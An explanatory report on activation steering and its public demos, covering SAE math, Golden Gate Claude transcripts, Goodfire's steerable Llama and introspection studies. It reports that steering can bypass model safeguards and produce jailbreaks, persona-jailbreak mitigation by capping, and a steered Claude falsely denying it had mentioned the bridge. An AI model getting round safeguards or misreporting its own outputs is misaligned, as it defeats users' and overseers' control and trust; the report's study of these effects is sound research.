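# Public activation-steering demos and what users did with them

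## How feature steering works and which releases offered it to the public

Activation steering changes what an AI model produces by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights or requiring a different prompt. Researchers have long used such alterations to test ideas about how models work inside, and since May 2024 the public has been able to try them too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered a version of Claude for 24 hours that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in most conversations. Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting models, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and testing the internal parts of open models, let visitors choose the alteration themselves. Some developers hope the same technique can keep models from harmful behaviour, so it matters what the demos show about how much control steering gives and who gets that control.

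### Activations, features and labels

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. The most important of these for steering is the residual stream, a running vector for each token that is usually several thousand numbers long. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that this vector starts as a numerical representation of the token, each layer adds an update to it, and the model converts the final result into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer's input includes the updates from earlier layers, changing the vector partway through the stack also changes the input to every later layer.

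A single number in the vector seldom has a clear meaning. Many researchers work instead from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions nearly at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second neural network that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind Golden Gate Claude, trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero:

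fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ and aᵢ are learned weights for feature i, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of x as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training penalises the squared distance between x and x̂ and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty leads the network to represent each token with few features. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, but roughly 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active. The rebuilt vector explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the original, so the features could leave up to 35 percent unexplained.

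An SAE identifies features only by number. To name them, operators usually collect passages on which a feature is active and ask another language model what the passages have in common. For *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire used Claude to write the labels and drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths, not only the strongest. Goodfire then scored each label by whether it helped a model tell a passage that activates the feature from a distractor that does not. The method had trouble with many of the most influential features, which often activate on punctuation or formatting tokens. Claude tended to label these features by the token and miss the contextual information they stored there.

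Labels of this kind describe what activates a feature but don't establish what happens when someone turns it up. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function, and they used steering to check. One of their features activated on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on a typo in English prose. When they held it at three times its normal maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, the model predicted what a buggy program would have printed without the bug.

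The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations nearly all refer to the bridge, while weaker ones also include other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the paper, argues that the median passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. This is evidence that the label poorly describes the feature's usual role. It matters less for predicting what a steered model will write, because steering pushes the feature to the strong end of its range and beyond.

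A steering direction can also be computed without an SAE. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the mean over all the characters from the model's mean activation when it answered as its ordinary self. Researchers can use the resulting direction to measure how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona. Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with directions built in a similar way from a handful of positive and negative examples. The example-based directions worked about as well as features for two of the seven concepts tested and gave nothing useful for the other five. The comparison favours features, because the team chose concepts they already knew how to steer with features and tuned the strengths by hand. They also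 expected that the example-based approach might do as well or better with more examples.

### How steering differs from a prompt and from fine-tuning

A system prompt is text that an operator places before a conversation. The model processes it like any other text, and the user's messages can affect how closely the model follows it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, and the new behaviour lasts until someone changes the weights again. Steering adds no text and changes no weights. An operator can switch it off between replies and run the same prompt with and without it, which makes a side-by-side demo easy to build.

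When Anthropic announced Golden Gate Claude, it said it had neither told the model to pretend to be a bridge nor trained it on new data. It called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The change is precise in that it is made along a single known direction, but it may still change the model's behaviour in more than one respect. Goodfire went further in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, arguing that direct changes to a model's internals can be significantly more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning alone. Whether that is true depends on the results of steering and can't be determined from how it works.

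### Four ways of changing an activation

Let h be the residual-stream vector for one token and v a unit-length direction. The component of h along v, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how much of v is already present in h. The public demos used four operations on h.

The simplest adds the same push to every token, with s as the steering strength:

h′ = h + s·v

This is the default method on Neuronpedia's steering page. A positive strength adds the concept, and a negative one takes it away.

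Templeton and colleagues clamped features instead, and Goodfire's preview used the same arithmetic. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error ε that the reconstruction misses, so that h = x̂ + ε. They then replaced the activation of one feature j with a chosen value c, rebuilt the vector, and put the same error back. All the other terms cancel, which leaves:

h′ = h + (c − fⱼ(h))·dⱼ

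Clamping is therefore also an addition, but the amount added depends on how active the feature already was. Keeping ε protects the rest of the activation. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified account in which the rebuilt vector replaces the original. Doing that would also discard everything the SAE had failed to capture, which could make the model's output worse for reasons unrelated to the chosen feature.

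Neuronpedia offers a third method under the name "orthogonal decomposition". It keeps the part of the activation that does not lie along v and multiplies the part that does:

h′ = h + (s − 1)·⟨h, v⟩·v

A strength of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the component along the direction, and a negative strength reverses it. If the component is already zero, no strength has any effect, so this method can amplify or suppress a concept but cannot introduce one.

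Capping, the method of the Assistant Axis paper, acts only when the component leaves a permitted range:

h′ = h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The formula sets a floor, although the method's name suggests a ceiling. It raises a component below the threshold τ to exactly τ and leaves the vector unchanged if the component is above τ, because the minimum is then zero. Lu and colleagues add in a footnote that replacing min with max gives a ceiling. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also describes the method as a lower bound. The documentation in Neuronpedia's *Steering*, however, describes its "projection cap" as a limit that activations may not exceed, and identifies it as the Assistant Axis method. The two descriptions agree if the vector is reversed, since a floor of τ along v is a ceiling of −τ along −v. Whether a setting from the paper has the same effect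 on the website therefore depends on which way the vector points.

If a token's activation has a component of 3 along v, and the SAE's feature activation is also 3, adding 40 raises the value to 43, while clamping to 40 sets it to 40. A cap at 2 has no effect under the paper's formula, which treats 2 as a floor, but lowers the value to 2 under the ceiling version. The table also includes two other starting values and rescaling by a factor of 2.

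| Component before | Add 40 | Clamp to 40 | Rescale by 2 | Cap as floor at 2 | Cap as ceiling at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 40 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 90 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 2 |

Addition preserves the differences in a feature's activation between tokens, but clamping removes them by setting the feature to the same value on every token. A passage about the bridge and a passage about tax law then have the same activation, so the feature no longer carries any information about the text to later layers. Clamping can even lower a feature whose activation was already above the clamp value. Real activations are messier than those in the toy example. If the SAE had captured only 2 of the 3 units and left the last in the error term, clamping to 40 would have resulted in a component of 41.

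Strength numbers are not comparable across tools. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the highest activation a feature reached in the SAE's training data, and they mostly tried values between −10 and 10. At 10 times its maximum, the bridge feature led Claude to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. At around 100 times, clamped features typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They found that interesting results usually required values outside the natural range, perhaps because a feature normally acts together with several related ones and has to be pushed harder when it acts alone. Goodfire nonetheless limited its preview to values between −1 and 1 times the maximum activation it had observed. Neuronpedia multiplies the vector by a raw number. A worked example in its documentation uses a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, for a total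 of 154, which is hard to interpret without knowing the usual length of the residual vector at that layer. Lu and colleagues dealt with this in their steering experiments by scaling the push to the vector's average length.

Capping needs a threshold as well as a direction. Lu and colleagues set theirs using the distribution of components along that direction over 912,000 sampled responses, and found that the 25th percentile best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving the model's abilities. Capping one layer was not enough, so for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, they capped 16 neighbouring layers at once. The later paper on languages found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages, where the model's ordinary state may be at a different point on the axis.

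### The public releases

The releases below differ in who chose the intervention and in whether they showed an unsteered reply to the same message beside the steered one. Both differences affect what a visitor could learn. "None mentioned" means that the operator's description of the release doesn't mention such a comparison.

| Release | Model | Who chose the intervention | Unsteered reply alongside | Still open |
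|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | No, closed after 24 hours |
| Neuronpedia steering page and API, 2024 | Several open models, among them Gemma 2 2B | The user, from listed features or an uploaded vector | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma Scope demo, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | The user | Yes, on the linked steering page | Yes |
| Goodfire research preview, September 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The user, from features that Goodfire had screened | None mentioned | No |
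| Transluce's Monitor, October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The user, guided by descriptions of neurons | None mentioned | Unconfirmed |
| Goodfire's Ember API, December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | The developer, by hand or through Auto Steer | None mentioned | No |
| Goodfire's Paint with Ember, 2025 | SDXL-Turbo, an image model | The user, by painting on a canvas | None mentioned | Unconfirmed |
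| Assistant Axis demo, January 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | The researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Jacobian lens demo, 2026 | Qwen at launch, then also Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS models | The user, by choosing concepts to steer or swap | None mentioned | Yes |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* demo (2024) was the most explicitly educational of these, introducing visitors to interpretability from the beginning on a small open model. According to *Gemma Scope*, the demo's sparse autoencoder (SAE) is applied to layer 20 and has about 16,000 features. Anthropic extracted far more from Claude, 34 million.

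Most of the other demos used SAE features, but the research lab Transluce worked with neurons, the model's own units. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a written description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so people could search and steer the model's internals in ordinary language. Transluce built its Monitor interface on those descriptions.

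Paint with Ember applied feature steering to image generation. SDXL-Turbo divides an image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each with its own activation vector, and a user who paints "dog" on part of the canvas sets the strength of that concept in the patches underneath. Single SAE features were too fine-grained to paint with, so Goodfire grouped features that occur together. The text prompt only guides the style. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains that prompt and painted activations could interact in unintuitive ways when they conflicted, and that test users enjoyed the tool more without this conflict. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API". The notice does not mention the painting tool.

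Anthropic researchers developed the Jacobian lens, and Neuronpedia hosts the demo. The lens lists words that a model appears to be using in its computation but has not written. When Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and Neuronpedia reports that "spiders" tops the lens's list while the model computes the answer. Users can also intervene on the words they see. In *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a third-party version of the tool, "steer" uses the same addition formula to add a word's direction at every selected layer. "Swap" exchanges the amounts of two words' directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

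### Three meanings of control

Operators describe all these releases in terms of control, but "control" can mean different things. One meaning is the developer's power to decide how a model behaves for everyone who uses it. With Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic chose the feature and its setting, and visitors could only talk to the resulting model. Lu and colleagues mean the same kind of control when they write that stabilising a model's persona gives its developers "more control over behavior" in conversations with people in distress. A few transcripts can show that a developer has some control of this kind, because the only evidence needed is a visible and repeatable change.

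Neuronpedia's sliders and Goodfire's canvas offer users control over how a model's answers change. For that control to work, a feature's label has to match its effect, the strength has to suit the model, and the rest of the answer has to stay usable. When Goodfire launched Ember, it acknowledged that finding the right features and strengths in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B was a challenge. To address this, it offered Auto Steer, which picks both from a short written request. Users are then asking for changes in words again, and whether this works better than giving the model the same request directly is an empirical question.

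The most demanding sense is reliable prevention, where a model must not do something even when a user tries to make it. Goodfire presented Ember partly as a way to do this, with a system that detects the pattern of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) and then turns up a feature for refusal. Capping has the same purpose. Lu and colleagues used it to cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This is a large reduction, but it still leaves a determined user many ways to succeed. In the demo's launch note, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invite readers to attack the capped model and acknowledge that it is "not unbreakable of course".

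Giving users more control over a model can make misuse harder to prevent. Templeton and colleagues found that steering could bypass Claude's safeguards as well as change its manner, and Goodfire expected that steering a model towards or away from particular features would produce jailbreaks. Goodfire therefore filtered out a significant portion of the harmful features before opening its preview, and moderated users' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers who wanted the missing features had to request them by email.

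## Golden Gate Claude: transcripts and reactions from a 24-hour release

On 23 May 2024, two days after publishing *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet on claude.ai and announced it in *Golden Gate Claude*. The paper's experiments used the version of Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were then using, so apart from the steering, visitors were talking to a familiar assistant. They switched to it by clicking a Golden Gate logo on the right side of the page. A notice under every reply described the model as experimental and ended "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model."

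Anthropic said it wanted to let people "see the impact our interpretability work can have". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, and the company argued that being able to find and alter a feature suggested researchers were beginning to understand how language models work. It said the same technique could strengthen or weaken features for dangerous code, criminal activity or deception, and might one day make models safer. The bridge feature was a harmless example that Anthropic had studied well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that it was, on average, the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, so it did not depend on the English name.

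Anthropic did not say in its announcement how far it had turned the feature up. Visitors' transcripts don't show whether the demo used the paper's setting of ten times the normal maximum, at which the model identified itself as the bridge. One user asked the model twice who it was, and both times it answered that it was Claude. That would be consistent with a weaker setting, but it could also be explained by chance variation in the model's replies or by the question being worded differently from the paper's.

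Anthropic's announcement includes no usage figures or conversation logs, and the users and journalists who wrote about the demo cite none either. The surviving record consists of what users chose to copy, so funny and strange exchanges are overrepresented.

### What people asked it to do

Anthropic's own examples were requests that the model could still answer reasonably while bringing up the bridge. It recommended spending $10 on the toll to drive across, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

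The software developer Simon Willison gave the model ordinary tasks with a clearer standard of success and reported the results on his blog on 24 May (Willison, 2024). When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", explained as a reference to the bird's orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. When he asked for a really tasty recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the reply was laid out as a recipe, with measured ingredients and seven numbered steps, though it used a nonexistent verb, "divtain". The ingredients included flour, sugar and two kinds of chocolate, but also a box of bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. The cook was to fly over the bridge in a hot air balloon, and the finished dish was supposed to stay open to pedestrians.

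The steering damaged the answer as well as adding a theme to it, although Anthropic called it a "precise, surgical change". The model still followed the form of the request, but the contents were useless to someone who wanted pretzels. A user called Jskf made the same complaint in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024). Jskf thought the setting "breaks the model too much", because the model misread questions as well as drifting towards the topic.

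Questions about identity produced mixed results. Anthropic predicted that the model would probably say it looked like the bridge if asked what it imagined it looked like, but it told some users that its name was Claude and that it had no body. The Neuro AI Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, described its own session on 28 May in *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*. The writer combined some of the lab's replies with others found on X, presented them as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient, and asked Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, for a diagnosis. Opus listed confabulation, repeated returns to one subject, and a lack of insight alongside preserved grammar and fluency, and it suggested two forms of frontotemporal dementia. The symptoms describe the transcripts fairly, but the diagnosis means little because the writer had chosen the examples and told Opus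 in advance that the patient had dementia.

### A game in which the bridge was forbidden

A much fuller record is *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), a conversation with fifteen replies posted on 24 May. It includes questions about identity, demands for an explanation and a test of whether the model could follow an instruction not to mention the bridge.

In its first reply, the model welcomes the user to the bridge and describes the day's clear views. Asked who it is, it correctly gives its name and maker, then says that it is particularly fascinated by the bridge and has no physical form. When the user asks why it is obsessed, it denies any obsession and says its role is to provide information about notable landmarks. The user asks why it then keeps mentioning the bridge, and the model replies that it doesn't and calls the impression "an illusion". It falsely claims that its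 first reply never mentioned the bridge, concedes in the same sentence that the reply described views of it, and then offers to stop.

The user turns the offer into a game in which the model may not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for the next ten responses. The model accepts but names "the iconic San Francisco bridge" in its reply, and proposes playing with other landmarks instead. The user insists on the original subject, and the model names the San Francisco bridge again while restating the rule. When the user asks how it is today, its reply names neither, although it mentions low fog and the winds that blow through the bay area. This is the only reply between the start of the game and the end of the conversation that literally follows the rule. When the user asks again who it is, the model mentions recreating San Francisco's landmarks digitally and says it will try to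 answer without the massive bridge. The user declares the game lost. The model replies that it couldn't resist, then promises both to stop trying to avoid the subject and to be more obedient.

The user and the model play again. The model agrees to be extra careful but names both forbidden things in doing so. When the user asks where it is, it replies that it can't answer because that would involve the iconic bridge, then offers a bright orange colour and churning fog as hints that it is nowhere near San Francisco. The user asks why it mentioned the city, and it denies having done so. The user rules that even denials count, and the model concedes the round and promises to mention neither the city nor the bridge. When the user asks again where it is, it places itself on the Pacific coast, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. The user points this out, and the model writes that it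 "clearly cannot resist" and supposes that it should embrace the bridge.

Some of these breaches are weaker evidence of steering's effect than others. Restating a rule about San Francisco without naming the city is hard, and an unsteered model might have done the same. The last failure is stronger evidence because the user had just tightened the rule, the model had just promised to obey it, and the next question did not mention the bridge. Nobody ran the same conversation on ordinary Sonnet, so the transcript can't show how much worse steering made the model at such games. However, an unsteered assistant would have little reason to place itself beside the bridge.

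Telling a model not to mention something normally has some effect on its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly their activations represented the word. The models represented it less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, but still more strongly than when nobody had mentioned it. If Anthropic clamped the bridge feature in the demo as it had in the paper, the feature returned to the same value on every token, so nothing the user typed could reduce the push towards the bridge. The model still received the instruction as text, and could repeat it, discuss it and admit to breaking it.

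The developer's intervention therefore overrode the user's explicit, repeated instruction. The user's only effective control was the logo that turned the steered model on and off.

### Whether the model noticed its own compulsion

The line about being unable to resist reads like someone noticing their own habit, and other visitors got similar replies. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes the model as mostly unaware of its own strangeness, though its frustrated output occasionally hinted at fleeting self-awareness. Its example is a user who asked for an apple pie recipe and specified that it leave out the bridge.

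The order of events in the long transcript counts against this interpretation. The model denied a fixation when the user first asked about one, and admitted to it only after the user had pointed out specific failures. A model processes its own earlier replies as part of the conversation, so by then it could infer from them that it kept bringing up a bridge, as any other reader could. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, excludes such cases from the definition of introspection and gives a nearly identical example, in which a model steered to obsess over a concept may recognise the obsession after a few sentences. To count as introspection, a report must depend on the internal state through some route other than the model's own output.

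Lindsey's experiments, first published in October 2025, test for this with concept injection, which combines activation steering with a question. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average over other words to get a vector representing the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. In injection trials, Lindsey added the vector while the model read the question and replied, and in control trials added nothing. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the right concept, and reported an injection before the concept's name had appeared in the reply. The last condition rules out cases where the model learns of the injection by reading its own reply.

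Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The ordinary versions of the Claude models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. To check whether the injections just made the model more inclined to answer yes, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. These results suggest that a model can sometimes detect steering through introspection, but they don't support everything it then writes about the experience. Lindsey warns that descriptions of an injected thought as overly intense or unnatural may be embellishments.

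Golden Gate Claude's behavior resembles the failures in Lindsey's experiment more than the successes. At high strengths, models fixated on the injected concept and stopped reporting the injection. One given the vector for "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey steered at later layers, models sometimes noticed the concept only after writing the word, which fails the test. One denied any injected thought, mentioned amphitheaters, and then corrected itself. Visitors saw similar behavior in May 2024. Detection also peaked about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers, while the bridge feature came from the middle layer of Sonnet.

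What the model is asked matters as much as the strength of the injection. The demo's visitors had not told the model that someone might be injecting concepts. Lindsey tested a similar situation by asking Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept itself. Lindsey also tested Claude 3 Sonnet, the demo's model, and the much newer Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

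Other researchers have since tried the experiment on open models. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), models rarely detected steering until the researchers trained them to, and they could then detect it for concepts absent from the training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers stopped the steering before asking about it, and the injection barely changed the chance that the model would answer yes. They concluded that the information was present in the model but did not show in its plain answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a successful replication with 821 concepts. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, often guessing "apple". The studies used different prompts and defined detection differently, so the rates below show a range rather than a ranking.

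| Work | Model | Injections detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the right concept named | 0 of 100 |
| *Steering Awareness* | Four open models | 0 to 7.9% before training, 86.9 to 95.5% after | 0% |
| *Latent Introspection* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | One Qwen and one Llama model | Substantial, varying by layer | 0 of 30 and 0 of 50 |

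A model can correctly say yes when asked about an injected thought without introspecting. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, injection made yes more likely for both kinds of question, and this general shift accounted for the whole apparent effect. Control questions put to Opus 4.1 suggest that larger models may not have this problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately but questions how they do it. A model might represent its own internal state as such, or it might react to an irregularity in its processing and then report that something is odd, without any self-knowledge.

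In the reports from May 2024, the model most likely noticed that it kept mentioning the bridge by reading its own replies and the user's complaints about them. Nobody tested whether Golden Gate Claude could also detect the change from within, and later experiments leave open the possibility that a model might occasionally do so. Noticing also gave the model no visible control over the behavior, since in the long transcript it mentioned the bridge again after every admission.

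### Affection, unease and overreach

Many people preferred the steered model to the more useful standard one. When the demo closed, Willison added a farewell to his post: "We'll miss you, Golden Gate Claude." Mowshowitz quoted a post by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, who wrote that he loved the model. Mowshowitz also noted that some people found it "a little disturbing to tie Claude up in knots like this".

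In an interview later that year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the release "half a joke" that nonetheless illustrated the method, and said the intervention had somehow made the model seem more human than any other version. Fridman heard a sadness in its focus on the bridge and thought that people had quickly fallen in love with the model. Amodei said that everyone can think of a person with an obsession, so an obsessive model seems to have a strong personality. That would account for the sympathy without assuming that the model felt anything. It also means that users' sense of meeting a person is poor evidence of how the model worked, since Anthropic had produced the obsession by turning up a single feature.

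Some press coverage drew conclusions that the demo couldn't support. *The great AI jailbreak* (2024), an article in Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, treated the demo as a case of Anthropic jailbreaking its own model and thereby exposing "a severe vulnerability". But a jailbreak works through a prompt, whereas in the demo Anthropic altered a model it already controlled, and visitors to claude.ai had no access to the feature or its setting. Steering does raise a related safety concern, because Anthropic's paper had found that it could get round Claude's safeguards, and anyone can steer an open model on their own computer.

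The UCSF Neuro AI Lab raised a more relevant concern, that someone could steer a model to favour a particular politician. It warned against relying blindly on systems designed by large companies with their own interests. The bridge game partly supports this concern, since users' instructions did not undo the steering. But the bridge was impossible to miss and Anthropic had put a notice under every reply, so the demo offered no evidence on whether people would recognise a subtler change that nobody had told them about.

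A year later, the demo was being used to explain other chatbots' behaviour. When Elon Musk's chatbot kept returning to a political subject in May 2025, Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed to Golden Gate Claude and wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation" for such an obsession than boosted features. Output alone can't support that inference, because a system prompt that tells a model to raise a subject can also make it do so everywhere.

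Researchers argued about how much of the excitement was deserved. Before the paper came out, Stephen Casper, a critic of this line of research, had published ten predictions about it. He expected examples of features turned up and down, and doubted that Anthropic would show its method beating existing tools at a practical task. The outcomes he had rated as more likely than not were exactly the ones that occurred. Casper accused Anthropic of relying on cherry-picked demonstrations and raised the possibility of "safety washing", or presenting research as more useful for safety than it is. Mowshowitz thought Casper's criticism was a useful correction for people who had become overexcited, but an unreasonable standard for a paper meant to test whether the technique worked at all. He also found Roose's column on the research reasonably accurate, but thought it tended to overstate the advance.

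Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, attributed much of the hype to people who had never come across steering and were astonished that anyone could make a model obsessed with a bridge. He thought Anthropic's work differed from earlier steering "in degree not kind", although he praised some of the more abstract features and thought Sonnet was the largest model he had seen steered. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* grants that the paper and the demo together established what the bridge feature means at very high activation. That finding is narrower than the idea that Anthropic could now read and rewrite Claude's concepts at will. Neither the paper's bridge example nor the demo compared steering with simply asking Claude to talk about the bridge.

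Several users wanted to adjust the steering themselves, which only Anthropic could do. Jskf wanted a slider for the clamped value. Jonathan Mannhart, another user quoted by Mowshowitz, agreed that the model was not useful as released, but thought a similar model with adjustable strength could make learning more fun if he could choose the topic. Mowshowitz imagined a panel of such settings that would let users turn up brevity and humour and set flattery below zero.

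## Goodfire's steerable Llama: what the operator observed and how the service ended

On 25 September 2024 Goodfire opened a chat page where people could talk to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and use sliders to turn its features up or down. Visitors to Golden Gate Claude had asked for this kind of control. Until then, most interpretability research had reached the public as papers or as websites for browsing features. Goodfire wanted visitors to discover the method's strengths and weaknesses by using it.

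### How the preview worked

Goodfire attached its SAE to the residual stream at layer 19, and each slider clamped one of the SAE's features. The company trained the SAE on Llama's activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and language models. An SAE trained on ordinary web text also found interesting features, but they did not transfer as well to chat. Goodfire conjectured that many features that influence a model's behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. One of these features might set the style of the coming reply, and an SAE that has never processed such tokens can't find it.

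The team also tried mixing chat with web text and other sources. This produced a wider variety of features, but many more of them were rarely or never active. Many had a clear meaning but seemed to the team much less suitable for steering. Goodfire tentatively suggested that features become interpretable before they become useful for steering, perhaps because the encoder learns faster than the decoder. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and therefore what label it gets, while the decoder provides the direction used for steering. If this is right, a slider could have an accurate label but very little effect.

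Goodfire also tested whether Claude's labels could distinguish a feature from others with similar labels. For each label tested, the team found the ten labels closest to it in meaning. They then gave a language model the label and four passages, only one of which activated the feature, and repeated this ten times. The labels were specific enough to distinguish even similar features.

The sliders could also set a feature to a negative value. An SAE of this type never produces negative activations, so the lower half of the slider covered values that no input could produce. Goodfire described these settings as a way to block a feature, but under the clamping formula they also push the activations in the opposite direction on tokens where the concept was absent.

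### Finding a feature to change

The SAE offered thousands of features, and a visitor who disliked a reply had no obvious way to tell which ones had contributed to it. Searching the labels helped only if the visitor could guess how Claude had described the right feature. Goodfire therefore added an attribution step that traces a reply back to the features that contributed to it.

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Goodfire took the logit of the token the model had produced, z(t), and subtracted the average over all tokens, z̄:

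L = z(t) − z̄

It then calculated the gradient of L, which estimates how much L would change if a feature's activation changed slightly. The software did this for every feature i at every earlier position p in the conversation and added up the positions:

Aᵢ = Σₚ ∂L / ∂fᵢ(p)

The interface showed the visitor the features with the highest totals. Goodfire used logits because a gradient based on the token's log-probability also credits features that only suppressed rival tokens, which made the results confusing. Subtracting the average excluded features that raise the scores of many or all tokens. Adding the values across positions identified effective features much more reliably than taking the largest value or showing each position separately.

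Attribution narrowed an open-ended search to a short list of candidates. It could not predict exactly what a slider would do, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change on one token, while the sliders made large changes throughout whole replies.

Mark Bissell of Goodfire demonstrated the same approach at a developers' conference in 2025, using the company's later product, Ember. According to AI Engineer, the conference's organiser, Bissell gave a Llama model an email address and told it never to reveal it. The model agreed, then returned the address as soon as Bissell asked for it. Bissell could select a token in the failed answer and examine the features behind it. The blogger Strad reports that the fix was to turn up a feature for discussions of sensitive information. AI Engineer describes the result as showing only that someone can inspect and change a particular failure,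 in contrast to the software-style guarantees Goodfire aspired to. A company protecting its customers' addresses would also need to know whether the fix still worked when a user phrased the request differently.

### What the team noticed from heavy use

Building the preview let Goodfire's researchers try many interventions quickly, and they described several patterns. They reported impressions without counts, but they knew the system well and had a commercial interest in its working.

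Some features could be steered reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire conjectured that the model may spread a concept over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only the part of the concept computed by that point, and later layers would add the rest unaltered, so the slider would not affect most of it. Users could not have told the two kinds of feature apart without trying them.

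The team also found that strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, while preventing one often meant setting several to negative values. They noticed this with "echo features", their term for near-duplicates that activate on similar inputs. The penalty used in training the SAE makes such duplicates likely, because two features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Goodfire suggested that the difference came from self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for something missing. A model might amplify a feature that a user had strengthened but restore one that the user had suppressed. The duplicates may also account for some of the difference, since suppressing one leaves the others active.

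Whatever its cause, this asymmetry matters for safety. A demo in which a model takes up a new subject or voice doesn't show that steering can keep a model from doing something. That is harder, and the operator has to find every feature that could bring the behaviour back.

Claude's labels were least reliable for influential features on punctuation and special tokens. If Goodfire was also right about where the features that influence chat behaviour are active, some of the most useful sliders had the least informative names. Visitors could still find these features through attribution, but they would have had to experiment to learn what the features did. Goodfire thought that labels based on a feature's effects might be better, and proposed using AI agents to form and test hypotheses about a feature.

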